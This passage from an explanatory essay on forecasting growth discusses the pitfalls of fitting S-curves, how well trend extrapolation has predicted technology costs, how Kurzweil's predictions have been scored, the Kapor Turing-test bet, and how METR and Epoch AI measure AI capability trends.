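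In practice the bend is even harder to see than the table suggests, because forecasters have to estimate the underlying exponential from the same data. Suppose a quantity heading for a ceiling of 1,000 starts at 1, doubles every year at first, and is measured once a year. By the eighth measurement the exponential has reached 128 and the quantity 113. But an exponential that doubles every 1.02 years passes within 4 percent of all eight points, so a forecaster could mistake most of the bend for a slightly longer doubling time. Three years later, just past the inflection point, the newest measurement is 25 percent below the best-fitting exponential, and the bend is hard to miss. Modis's oil data followed the same pattern. An exponential fitted them about as well as an S-curve did until 1951, when production had reached around 20 percent of his ceiling.

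This assumes that the process is logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows how early data can fail to reveal the ceiling when it is not. In the logistic equation, the growth rate falls linearly from the start as the level rises, so perfect measurements of the early curve would in principle reveal the ceiling. But growth could also continue at full speed until the level reaches half the ceiling, and slow only then. Even infinitely many perfect measurements taken below that point would be consistent with every higher ceiling.

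In each of their simulated epidemics, a tenth of the population belongs to one group and nine tenths to another. In the first simulation, most of the larger group is immune. In the second, nobody in that group is immune, but its members take ten days to become infectious. The case counts are the same for about 18 days and then diverge sharply. Adoption of a new technology could follow the same pattern if its enthusiastic first users differ from everyone else.

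Sandberg and colleagues also tested the easier case in which the forecaster knows that the curve is logistic. They took five noisy points before the inflection point of a curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. Both are close to the true ceiling, but they had set the program to assume a ceiling between 0 and 2, which made its average estimate exactly right before it used any data. A forecaster studying a new technology has no such range to start from.

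Without that help, the software may not give an answer at all. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, a standard fitting program failed to fit a curve when the points stopped at the inflection point. When the points extended somewhat past it, the program worked, but its estimates of the parameter Cook wanted ranged from 0.83 to 1.70 across repeated runs. When the points extended further, the estimates ranged from 0.90 to 1.18.

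To measure the uncertainty in estimated ceilings, Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. They found that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10 percent, the estimated ceiling should be within 20 percent of the true one, with 90 percent confidence. By then, however, the quantity has at most one doubling left.

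Estimates of the ceiling made earlier in the growth process are very uncertain. Modis fitted an S-curve to world population over two thousand years, concluded that the process was 23 percent complete, and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, give or take 75 percent. These figures cannot all be right, because the 6 billion people alive in 2000 are about 0.3 percent of 1.75 trillion. Another fit in the same chapter, to population since 1900, has a ceiling below 10 billion, so the choice of starting date changed the ceiling more than 170-fold.

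S-curves fitted to early data also tend to underestimate the ceiling. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, estimated that he had made 15,000 to 20,000 fits in 22 years and warned that they are "generally biased toward a low ceiling". He tried to compensate by giving extra weight to the latest points and keeping the highest answer, yet his forecast for American Nobel laureates was still 18 percent too low ten years later. Sandberg and colleagues found that fits tend to place the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. They recommend treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound on the real one, unless there is reason to think that growth meets resistance very early.

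The date of the inflection point is easier to estimate than the height of the ceiling. While growth is exponential, doubling the ceiling delays the inflection point by only one doubling time. If a quantity doubles every year, raising its ceiling a thousandfold delays the inflection point by about ten years. A forecaster who is very wrong about the final level may therefore be only moderately wrong about when growth slows, although a ten-year error would still matter a great deal for planning.

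### Four reasons growth stops

Because the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data, a forecaster has to look for it in whatever limits the growth. Aircraft speed is an example of growth with a physical limit. The official record rose from about 975 km/h in 1945 to about 3,330 km/h in 1965. An American SR-71 spy plane raised it to 3,530 km/h in July 1976, only 6 percent faster, and no piloted jet has officially beaten that in the fifty years since.

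In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) attributes this plateau to the limits of ramjets, which have no compressor and rely on the plane's speed to compress incoming air. The SR-71's J58 engines were turbojets, which do have compressors. At high speed, they sent some of the air around the later compressor stages and into the afterburner, so they worked partly like ramjets.

The limit was heat. Air entering a fast plane's engine warms by an amount proportional to the square of the plane's speed. At 3.3 times the speed of sound, the air is above 400 °C when it reaches the compressor, and the J58's compressor could tolerate about 427 °C.

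A better compressor might have added a little speed, but a large increase needed another kind of engine, such as the rocket that had already carried the X-15 and its pilot at 7,274 km/h in 1967. Rockets never replaced jets in aircraft, partly because they burn their fuel in minutes and have to carry their own oxygen, and satellites took over much of the SR-71's work. So the speed record stopped rising even though a faster paradigm was available before jets set their last record.

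Concorde stopped flying because of cost. It carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, so the engineering worked. But it burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as an early Boeing 747, and only the national airlines of Britain and France, the countries that built it, ever operated a fleet. Passengers went back to flying at around 900 km/h, about as fast as the jets of the late 1950s.

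Growth can also stop because nearly everyone who wants a product has it. According to the market research firm IDC, manufacturers shipped about 170 million smartphones in 2009 and 1.47 billion in 2016. Shipments then fell, and in 2024 they were about 1.24 billion. The phones kept getting better, but most buyers already owned one and could wait longer before replacing it. Modis likewise predicted that computing would fall far short of Kurzweil's ultimate figures because people would no longer want so much of it. He compared it to pocket calculators, which nobody now asks to be thinner. But demand for computation has no limit as obvious as the one for smartphones, which is that most people need only one.

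Societies sometimes stop using a technology that works and sells. Nuclear reactors produced about 30 percent of Germany's electricity around 2000. Parliament passed a law in 2002 to phase them out, later extended their lives, and then restored the phase-out after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, the result of political decisions that a growth curve fitted to reactor output in the 1980s could not have predicted.

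Modis sees such episodes as evidence that society regulates itself without knowing it. American road deaths stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for about sixty years from the mid-1920s, despite enormous changes in cars and traffic laws, and he took this to be a level that society tolerates. He attributed the fall after 1980 to travellers switching to aircraft. But Americans drove more than twice as many miles in 2023 as in 1980, while deaths per 100,000 people fell from about 22 to 12. Driving had become much safer, so the level that had held for sixty years was not a law.

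US oil production reached a limit that new technology later raised. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert calculated that production would peak around 1970 if the country's recoverable oil totaled 200 billion barrels, and around 1965 if it totaled 150 billion. Production did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and fell to 5 million by 2008. Then companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which made it profitable to extract oil from shale. Production passed the old peak in 2018 and averaged 13.2 million barrels a day in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration.

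Modis's S-curve for total US oil production, published when the shale boom was just beginning, implies a ceiling of about 210 billion barrels. By a rough sum of the official yearly figures, the country passed that level around 2015 and has now produced more than 250 billion. The ceiling depended on how much oil was worth extracting, and new technology increased that amount even though there was no more oil in the ground than before.

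### Ceilings called too early

Extrapolating an exponential for too long is an obvious mistake. Predicting that growth will level off next year usually seems more sensible, but it can be just as wrong.

The International Energy Agency repeatedly underestimated the growth of solar power. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the agency's main scenario projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world reached that in 2016. By the end of 2024, capacity had risen to nearly 1,900 gigawatts, with about 450 added that year, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. Later editions of the scenario repeated the error by projecting that yearly installations would soon level off.

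In the agency's defence, it describes these as scenarios based on existing policies, not as forecasts, and governments kept adopting new policies. Alexander also simplifies when he writes that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year. Capacity rose by about 80 percent in 2011 and only about 20 percent in 2021, which someone could easily have taken for the upper part of an S-curve. But growth returned to more than 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, whereas the percentage growth rate of a logistic curve only falls.

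The United Nations made a similar mistake with falling birth rates. In its main projections up to 2008, it assumed that fertility in every country would eventually move to 1.85 children per woman. South Korea was then at about 1.2, so the projection required its rate to rise. Instead, it fell to 0.72 in 2023, before rising slightly to 0.75 in 2024. Birth rates cannot fall below zero, but nothing in the earlier data put their floor near 1.85.

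Alexander chose these cases as famous failures, so they show that the mistake is possible and can last for years, but not how common it is. Epidemic forecasters have made it repeatedly. *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* (Lee, Lei and Mallick, 2020) fitted a more flexible S-curve to early case counts and estimated that the United States would have 1,760,569 cases in total. Reported US cases had passed that number by early June 2020 and eventually exceeded 100 million. Sandberg and colleagues cite another 2020 forecast, of 14.12 million infections worldwide. The reported count is now above 770 million.

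These forecasters missed later waves and new variants, which a single S-curve cannot represent. Unlike most technology forecasters, they had the advantage of a known upper limit, since an epidemic cannot infect more people than there are. In the simplest model, the share of people who must catch the disease before it starts to die out is 1 − 1/R, where R is the number of people each patient infects at the start. If R is 3, that share is two thirds. But early in an epidemic nobody knows R very well, and public health measures keep changing it.

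Modis's own ceilings have fared badly too. He wrote in 2012 that Moore's law would bring less than an eightfold increase in transistors per microprocessor before it ended. His latest example, Intel's Poulson processor, had 3.1 billion, so the limit was about 25 billion. Apple's M1 Max, which includes a graphics processor on the same piece of silicon, had 57 billion in 2021. He was right that growth would slow, though. Nvidia's largest graphics chip of 2012 had 7.1 billion transistors, and each of the two pieces of silicon in the company's 2024 Blackwell processor had 104 billion, a 15-fold increase in twelve years. That is a doubling about every three years instead of every two. Transistor counts kept growing even though clock speeds had nearly stopped rising long before, so a ceiling on one measure of computing is weak evidence about the others.

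His forecasts for the internet were further off. He thought use had reached its ceiling in the United States at 72 percent of the population and would rise little above 67 percent in the European Union. He expected it to climb from 18 percent to a ceiling of 33 percent in the rest of the world in ten years. Use is now above 90 percent in both the US and the EU. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, estimates that 74 percent of people worldwide were online in 2025, which implies a little over 70 percent outside the US and the EU.

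Modis thought the 33 percent limit was temporary. He expected Africa, China and India to come online much later, after a lull of about a decade while they built the necessary infrastructure. That lull never came, and the share of the world's population online roughly doubled between 2012 and 2022. Cheap smartphones let people skip much of that infrastructure, including home computers and telephone lines.

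Even a forecaster with good data has to choose which quantity to fit an S-curve to. In 2007, Modis considered fitting one to either Microsoft's quarterly revenue or its cumulative revenue, and noted that the two forecasts were dramatically different. He preferred to use cumulative revenue and thought the company might have filled half its niche, which would mean that its sales were about to decline. Annual sales rose from $51 billion in the year to June 2007 to $282 billion in the year to June 2025, more than tripling after inflation.

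He had made an exception for the case where Microsoft changed so much that it became, in effect, a different species. Its move into cloud computing might count as such a change. But anyone using a forecast that holds only while the company stays the same must also predict whether the company will change.

His forecast of AIDS deaths in the United States turned out much better. He fitted an S-curve to the figures up to 1988 and projected that AIDS would level off at 2.3 percent of all deaths, when many people feared it would keep spreading exponentially. The share did level off at about that height in the mid-1990s, then fell as effective drugs arrived. AIDS already caused roughly 1 percent of American deaths in 1988, so his data covered nearly half of the curve, which is about where his simulations with Debecker suggest such a fit becomes reliable. Some luck was also involved, because he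 found ten years later that the official figures he had used had changed by up to 80 percent.

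## How well trend extrapolation has predicted technology

An S-curve's ceiling is hard to estimate from early data, so a forecaster may do better to simply extend the trend. Researchers have tested that strategy on dozens of technologies by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available at a past date and comparing it with what happened next.

### Time and experience

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared several formulas by hindcasting the costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, solar panels and beer. One was a general form of Moore's law, under which costs fall by the same percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, named after an engineer who studied aircraft costs in 1936, under which costs fall by the same percentage every time cumulative production doubles. If production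 stops, costs keep falling under Moore's law but not under Wright's.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two agree because production tends to grow exponentially. When cumulative production doubles at regular intervals, a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall per year. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) repeated the comparison on 51 technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*. In their data for solar panels, each doubling of cumulative production cut the price by 23 percent, and cumulative production doubled every 2.2 years. Together these imply a fall of 11.4 percent a year, which matches the price series. Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law an advantage by supplying the true production figures for the years being forecast, but it still did only slightly better than a trend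 in time.

The laws would make different predictions if production stopped growing. If annual output of solar panels levelled off, cumulative production would take about 3 years to double, then 6, then 13, so the price would fall more and more slowly. Nagy and colleagues could not test this because production had departed from exponential growth for too few of the technologies they studied.

They also tested a formula from Nordhaus that combines the two laws. It fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison. Its extra adjustable constant had let it fit random variation in the data along with the trend. Anyone who picks a complicated growth curve because it fits history best runs the same risk.

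### Farmer and Lafond's error formula

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treat the cost of each technology as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ (the drift) is the average yearly change in y, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises the price this year, then under the model next year's expected fall starts from the higher price, whereas someone who had drawn a trend line would expect the price to return to the line.

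To forecast h years ahead, one starts from today's cost and applies the average change of the past m years h times. The expected squared error is

K² × (h + h²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from uncertainty about the drift, since m years of noisy data give only an estimate and any mistake in it recurs in every year of the forecast. (The full formula also multiplies the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3), because K is an estimate too. This doubles the squared error when m is 5 but hardly matters when m is 30.)

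The table gives the value of h + h²/m.

| Yearly changes on record (m) | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 20 | 60 |
| 33 | 5.8 | 13 | 32 |

Once the horizon is longer than the record, uncertainty about the trend outweighs all the future shocks.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each made from only six years of prices. The errors grew with the horizon as expected, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted. A year in which costs fall unusually fast tends to follow another such year. Adding one number for this tendency, the same for every technology, made the predicted errors match the actual ones. But Farmer and Lafond chose the number (0.63) to produce that match, and averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave only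 0.25, so the match is partly a result of fitting.

Their data on solar modules provide an example of a ten-year forecast. Modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Over the previous 33 years, μ was −0.10 and K was 0.15.

- The middle forecast for 2023 is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10), or $0.30.
- The bracket in the formula is 10 + 100/33, or 13, so the standard deviation is 0.15 × √13, or 0.54. The correction for streaks raises it to 0.73.
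- Two standard deviations on a logarithmic scale mean multiplying or dividing by e^1.46, which is about 4.3. The 95 percent range therefore runs from $0.07 to $1.29.

The same figures give about a one-in-twelve chance that modules would cost more in 2023 than in 2013. By late 2023, Chinese exporters were selling them for about 13 cents a watt, or roughly 10 cents in 2013 dollars, though buyers elsewhere often paid more. The export price was well below the middle forecast but still within the range.

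Technologies that improve faster are less predictable. For transistors, μ is −0.50 and K is 0.24, so the middle forecast is a 148-fold fall in price over ten years, and the range is 15-fold to about 1,500-fold.

These tests support extending an exponential for ten or even twenty years, with wide error bars. They don't support Kurzweil's claim of acceleration, because the model assumes constant drift. Progress at the longest horizons was slightly slower than forecast, though up to 11 years ahead the difference could easily be chance. But Farmer and Lafond cite studies that found faster-than-exponential improvement in computing over much longer periods, and think Moore's law may hold only over spans of 50 years or less.

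### The cost of solar power

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) applied a version of this method, based on Wright's law, to solar power, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water). In tests on past data, most of the later costs of solar power, wind and batteries fell within the forecasts' 95 percent range. The forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate because the cost record was short and erratic.

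Way and colleagues then collected 2,905 projections, from the models behind international climate policy, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 percent a year, and every projection was below 6 percent. The cost actually fell by 15 percent a year. Over the decade, the average projection would have cut the cost by about a quarter, while the real cost fell by about four fifths.

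Many of these models already contained Wright's law, but their builders had added limits on how fast solar power could spread and "floor costs" below which its price could not fall. Real prices repeatedly fell below those floors. The builders added the limits because some of the models would otherwise have switched to solar implausibly fast, but they had no good evidence for where to set them. A forecast published in 2010 that used plain Wright's law came far closer to the real cost in 2020 than these models did. The modellers called their results projections rather than forecasts, though governments used them to plan.

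### The technologies that get into the data

All these tests favour technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find, but they required at least ten consecutive years of costs and production for each technology, which excludes a product that failed after three years. Lafond and colleagues say that the database is not a representative sample, because its compilers took the data from published experience curves.

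Farmer and Lafond narrowed the sample further by removing 13 of their 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen. These included crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen about 14 percent a year. They chose which technologies to remove using the full record, which a forecaster in the past could not have seen. Of the 53 that remained, 39 were chemicals or metals and only a handful were computer hardware. Much of the chemical data came from a book published in 1972.

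According to Way and colleagues, the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Extrapolation works well for the minority that have already been improving for years, but it doesn't show which new technologies will join them. Experts also find this hard to predict. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the technologies that *MIT Technology Review* had picked as coming breakthroughs and found the magazine's forecasts poor.

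The laws are also less reliable beyond individual products. *Technological knowledge progress* applied them to 66 developing and emerging economies and found mixed evidence. Formulas that had performed almost equally well on products gave very different rates of progress for these economies.

A more important limit for AI is that nearly all the data measure the cost of a unit, such as a transistor or a kilowatt-hour, and not what people can do with it. The unit itself can also change, since a transistor on a modern chip is very different from one sold separately in the 1960s. A forecaster who correctly predicts the price of computation still has to guess which tasks it will make possible and whether anyone will want them done that way. Kurzweil's predictions for particular years depend on both guesses.

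### Scoring Kurzweil

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. In 2010, Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009. His best-known result is 127 correct out of 147, or 86 percent. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, helped spread that figure.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, organised an independent check in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers graded on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, graded them separately. Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results. In the table, "right" and "wrong" include the weaker grades. Kurzweil called another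 17 of his predictions "partially correct", which the table counts as neither.

| Judges | Year predicted | Statements | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The software engineer Dan Luu was harsher still. Luu, in *futurist predictions*, a review of well-known futurists, put Kurzweil's accuracy at about 7 percent.

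Part of the disagreement comes from who judges the predictions. The two groups of volunteers read the same 172 statements, and their results differed by 12 percentage points. Kurzweil had an obvious interest in a high score, and readers of Armstrong's results suspected that Kurzweil counted a technology as common once somebody sold it. They also pointed out that volunteers might mark a prediction false because they had never heard of an existing product.

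The percentage also depends on what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, for a score of 50 percent. Someone who treated the sentence as a single prediction would probably have scored it as zero. Splitting can also inflate a score, because a forecaster who is right about Moore's law can make separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and telephones and be credited with three successes for one insight.

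Partial credit also affects the scores. Kurzweil's 127 successes include 12 that he called "essentially correct", meaning they were a year or two off. Without them his score falls to 78 percent, so leniency about dates explains only a small part of the gap. Strictness about content makes a much bigger difference. One reader who required every part of a prediction to be right put the score at 10 to 20 percent, whereas Armstrong's own trial had found half of the predictions at least weakly true.

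These percentages don't account for how difficult each prediction was. For example, the 2019 prediction that the volunteers judged most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong thinks even 30 percent is far better than chance for predictions this specific, and he called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. But nobody has calculated how many predictions would come true by chance. A fair comparison would need other people's predictions from 1999, graded by the same judges. Without one, people can read the same figures quite differently. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply to Luu, discusses how the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky used Armstrong's two assessments to rate Kurzweil somewhere between "fine" and "mediocre".

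None of the independent checks support Kurzweil's claim of 86 percent accuracy. I think a score of 30 to 40 percent can plausibly be considered respectable for specific claims made ten years ahead, but the drop for 2019 suggests that his method works much less well over twenty years.

### Better at computing than at habits

Kurzweil's predictions were most accurate when the outcome depended mainly on the amount of computation. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion in 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, largely by searching positions very fast. His forecast of computing price-performance for 2019 was only about five years early.

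Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate when he named a specific device, because the trend in cost doesn't indicate which design will continue it. He expected carbon nanotubes to be common in computer circuits and spinning disks to have disappeared by 2019, but neither had happened.

Kurzweil's predictions about software have held up better, though many came true late. He expected speech recognition, machine translation in everyday conversation and the wide use of neural networks, none of which looked likely given the technology of 1999. Most became practical only in the late 2010s.

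Kurzweil's worst failures were predictions about how people would live. He predicted that by 2019 telephone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images, a convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available, and people would often prefer virtual encounters even when a human partner was nearby. All the volunteers who graded these predictions rejected them. The last one depended on people's preferences as well as on better hardware.

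Remote meetings show that people may not adopt a technology as soon as it is available. Kurzweil predicted that most meetings and most teaching would be remote by 2019. The technology existed, but most people preferred to meet in person until the 2020 pandemic forced them to stop. His prediction looked wrong in December 2019 but right by April 2020, and no one could have predicted the timing of that change from technical trends.

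Kurzweil defends his record by saying that critics forget how strange his predictions once sounded. *Ray Kurzweil Claims 2009 Predictions Mostly Inarguably Accurate* quotes him recalling that in the late 1990s there were no social networks or Wikipedia, and that people thought self-driving cars were centuries away. He can reasonably claim credit for predicting the direction of change. But the law of accelerating returns is supposed to supply dates, so a prediction of self-driving cars that is ten years early has failed by that standard.

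### 2029 and the Kapor bet

Some readers of the 2019 results suggested that Kurzweil's predictions are ten years too early, or that progress since 1999 has gone at half the speed he expected. Applied to his forecast of human-level AI by 2029, the first rule gives 2039 and the second gives 2059. Neither rule is very reliable, because his errors vary so much by subject and he did better on software, which includes AI. Kurzweil now expects human-level AI earlier than he forecast.

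Kurzweil bet on one version of this forecast in Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), *Bet 1*. The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if a judge who can communicate only by text cannot tell it from a person. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins.

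*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which are demanding. Three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece. The machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges' rankings have to place it at least level with two of the three people.

In 2014, the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil published his own conversation with the chatbot, which went poorly. He declined to claim victory and expected a long period of dubious claims.

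The later claims are stronger. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to adopt a particular persona. This result would not settle the bet, because the bet's two-hour format gives a suspicious judge far more chances to catch a machine out. But it makes Kapor's side look much weaker than it did in 2002. Kurzweil expected machines to get this far once people had reverse-engineered the brain, whereas language models did it by learning from text. If he wins, his reasoning about cheap computation will deserve more credit than his account of how people would use it.

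The bet was still open in October 2026. A year earlier, the 524 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an AI an 85 percent chance of passing under its rules. In July 2025, traders on *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a small prediction market, gave him a 60 percent chance of winning. The market pays out on Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, declares him the winner, so its price also reflects the risk that nobody holds the 24 hours of interviews in time.

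## What the measurements of AI capability show

A Turing test gives a pass or a fail, so it can't show whether AI progress is speeding up or levelling off. Forecasters need a scale of ability to see that, and the shape of the curve depends heavily on which scale they choose.

### One trend on three scales

Most AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, report the percentage of problems that a model solves. Scores can't exceed 100 percent, so they have to level off as models approach that limit. This happens however fast the models are improving, because the benchmark is running out of unsolved problems.

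Epoch AI tries to avoid this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare pupils who sat different exams. The method estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every question together, from the record of which models solved what. In a common version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

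p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Ability has no ceiling in this equation. It has no natural unit either, since one could shift or stretch the whole scale without changing any prediction. On the scale Epoch AI chose, the best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, in roughly a straight line.

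METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures ability in human working time instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives the rule of thumb that, among the models METR has measured, about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the horizon at 80 percent success. By that rule, a gain of fifteen points a year means the horizon doubles three times a year.

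The table shows an imaginary series of models that starts with a horizon of one minute and gains exactly 15 ECI points a year. The last column gives the models' scores on an invented benchmark, where a model with an ECI of 150 solves half the problems and the odds of success double with every five additional points.

| Year | ECI | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 1 minute | 6% |
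| 1 | 145 | 8 minutes | 33% |
| 2 | 160 | 64 minutes | 80% |
| 3 | 175 | 8.5 hours | 97% |

Progress is linear in the second column, exponential in the third and logistic in the fourth. Someone who saw only the benchmark scores would think that progress had slowed sharply in the third year, even though the horizon grew by more than seven hours that year. The claim that AI is improving exponentially is therefore incomplete without a unit of measurement.

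### How METR measures a time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. They began with 170 tasks that a program could score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from seconds to many hours.

METR explains the procedure and posts new measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks while being timed, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For tasks with no reliable human time, METR relies on expert judgement. These tasks make up 29 percent of the current set, according to the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

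Each model then attempts every task, usually six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log2(t)

Here α reflects the model's ability and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is one half, so the 50 percent horizon is 2^(α/β). If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, for example, the horizon is 2^7, or 128 minutes. The same model would succeed on 77 percent of 32-minute tasks, and its 80 percent horizon would be 26 minutes. (This curve is logistic too, but it runs over task lengths for a single model. It has nothing to do with whether progress over the years follows an S-curve.)

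A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The even chance of success is an average across two-hour tasks, and a model's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On those that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

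METR plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon measured in minutes. In the 2025 data, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, removed or corrected some old ones, and remeasured 14 models (METR, 2026).

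| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row mixes the suites, because METR could not easily run its oldest models on the new tasks and kept their old scores.

On either suite, a later starting date gives a shorter doubling time, so growth since 2019 has been faster than exponential. But the rate is uncertain. Changing the suite raised estimated growth since 2023 from about 4.6-fold to 7-fold a year, because it lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different trend. In March 2026, it also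 corrected a statistical error that had affected its estimates.

### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. The January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). This was twice the estimate for the previous leader, released two months earlier, but METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy." The interval was too wide to show whether progress had sped up or the estimate was too high.

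In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A model that passes almost every task could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, so the chart became unreliable in the range that most interested both supporters and critics of the exponential.

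On 20 November 2026, METR released an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in their title that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

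### A logistic curve through METR's data

The best-known attempt to find an S-curve in these measurements is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), by Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's original scores for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. If the curve was right, the horizon's growth had begun to slow eight months before the paper was published.

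METR had rejected logistic fits because it saw no slowdown and because small changes in early data can move the fitted ceiling enormously, as simulated S-curves also show. Ge and colleagues got a definite answer partly because they minimised the squared error in minutes. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same whether the horizon is ten seconds or ten hours.

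With that choice, the few largest values determine the fit. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 173 minutes, so a curve that misses it by 20 percent is off by about 35 minutes, for a squared error of about 1,200. An early version of GPT-4 scored 5.4 minutes, so a curve that puts it at double that is off by only 5.4 minutes, for a squared error of 29. The 20 percent miss therefore adds 41 times as much squared error as the miss by a factor of two. On the logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 miss would count about 14 times as much as the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max miss.

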